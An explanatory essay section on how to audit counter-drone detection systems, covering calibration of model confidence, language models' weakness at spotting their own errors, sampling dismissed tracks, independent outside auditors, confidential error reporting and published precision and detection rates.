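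A model's stated confidence can be a more useful signal when combined with how well its repeated attempts agree. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three models that reason at length before answering. From a single attempt, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics and 0.69 in the humanities. Averaging it with the agreement between two attempts raised these figures to 0.84 and 0.75. The combination was much weaker on law questions, at 0.65, so a check that works on one subject may not work on another.

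Darkness can also make a system's confidence in its image classifications unreliable. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two small models on photographs of food, some of them blurred, compressed or darkened. One model's stated confidence averaged 87% to 90% in every condition, whether or not its answers were right. Its internal probabilities were far better at detecting errors, usually with an AUROC above 0.9. But in very dark images, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22% while both kinds of confidence barely changed. Ferdous recommends testing an image's quality before giving it to the model. The study used only 100 photographs per condition, but the result is a serious concern for operators who rely on cameras after dark.

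A confidence threshold set in good conditions can also fail in bad ones. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) set one on clear images and applied it unchanged to images with severe glare. The smaller model answered 2% of the clear images wrongly and 12% of those with glare. A larger model avoided all errors under glare by answering only 44% of the images. At an airport, the rest would go to reviewers, who might not have time for them.

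Language models are also poor at finding faults in what they have just written. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented the same errors either as the model's own output or as someone else's. On average, models missed roughly 64.5% of the errors presented as their own that they could correct when presented as someone else's. Prompting a model to continue with a word that signals a correction removed most of the gap. An auditor who uses a language model to check a written threat assessment should therefore submit it as an outside document, though this won't reveal errors that the model can't recognise.

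There is little direct evidence from drone detectors. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) tried to test whether a detector's uncertainty could identify its false alarms, but its two validation runs produced only six and five false alarms. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) found that the uncertainty from combined sensors was well calibrated but not the best predictor of failure. A step meant to give conflicting sensors less weight had no effect. Most of the test footage contained a drone, so a confident model that was usually right would have looked well calibrated anyway.

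This suggests using self-checks to choose which tracks people examine, not to estimate how often the system is wrong. An auditor could examine many of the dismissed tracks on which two models disagree and a smaller random sample of the rest. The auditor needs the random sample to find mistakes that every model makes with confidence.

### What outsiders add, and what secrecy prevents

A check that uses the same data as the system it checks tends to miss the same errors. A replay of old cases, for example, can't expose an error that staff also made when they labelled those cases. Better checks use information from other sources, such as flight records and unannounced test flights.

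An agency judging itself also has a reason to call an alarm justified. If soldiers destroy a drone and nobody recovers it, recording it as a threat protects them, their commander and the weapon's budget. The military's count of 11 drones shot down near the border and the conflicting official accounts of what happened in El Paso should therefore be read with caution. Internal audits can still be useful. The US Navy's own investigators criticised the captain of the USS Gettysburg, and insiders understand the equipment better than most outsiders. But whoever rules on an alarm should not report to the unit that acted on it, and should use criteria written before the event.

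An outside auditor can choose the random sample, fly test drones without warning and recheck some of the agency's own verdicts. If the auditor re-examines 100 alarms that the agency called justified and disagrees on 20, the agency's published precision is too high. The auditor needs access to the complete log because the agency could skew the result by choosing which cases the auditor sees.

Reports from pilots, neighbours and drone owners may reveal what the system missed. Auditors can sample dismissed tracks, but an object that the sensors never detected has no track, so no review of recorded tracks would have found the drone that reached Port Shuaiba unseen by radar. Staff may also know about near misses that they would rather not admit. In American aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes since 1976, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation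 if the person reported it within ten days. A similar scheme could encourage counter-drone crews to report that they nearly fired on a lawful aircraft. Such reports can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

Published error rates let outsiders compare systems if everyone measures the same thing. The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Most must report every year, and the largest every six months. Wei and colleagues argue that "accuracy" is too vague, because each company can choose the measure that makes it look best, and they recommend publishing precision and the detection rate instead. A company could claim that the system in the sampling example is 98.9% accurate, even though it catches an estimated 17% of threats. The law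 doesn't cover counter-drone systems, but a regulator could require similar reports for them and specify precision and the detection rate.

Secrecy prevents much of this. Agencies, like the developers of the European test method, have a good reason to withhold a list of blind spots. But when they withhold everything, buyers can't compare suppliers, and researchers can't find the kind of errors Bayizere found in his own public code.

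Agencies could safely publish more about their false alarms than about their misses. A yearly count of authorised drones wrongly flagged or destroyed, released some months late, would help an attacker little. But it would also press the agency to lower the count, and the quickest way to do that is to raise the confidence threshold, which makes the system miss more threats without the public knowing. Someone outside the agency with a security clearance therefore has to see both the false alarm rate and the miss rate. In the United States, a department's inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could do this without publishing which threats the system tends to miss.
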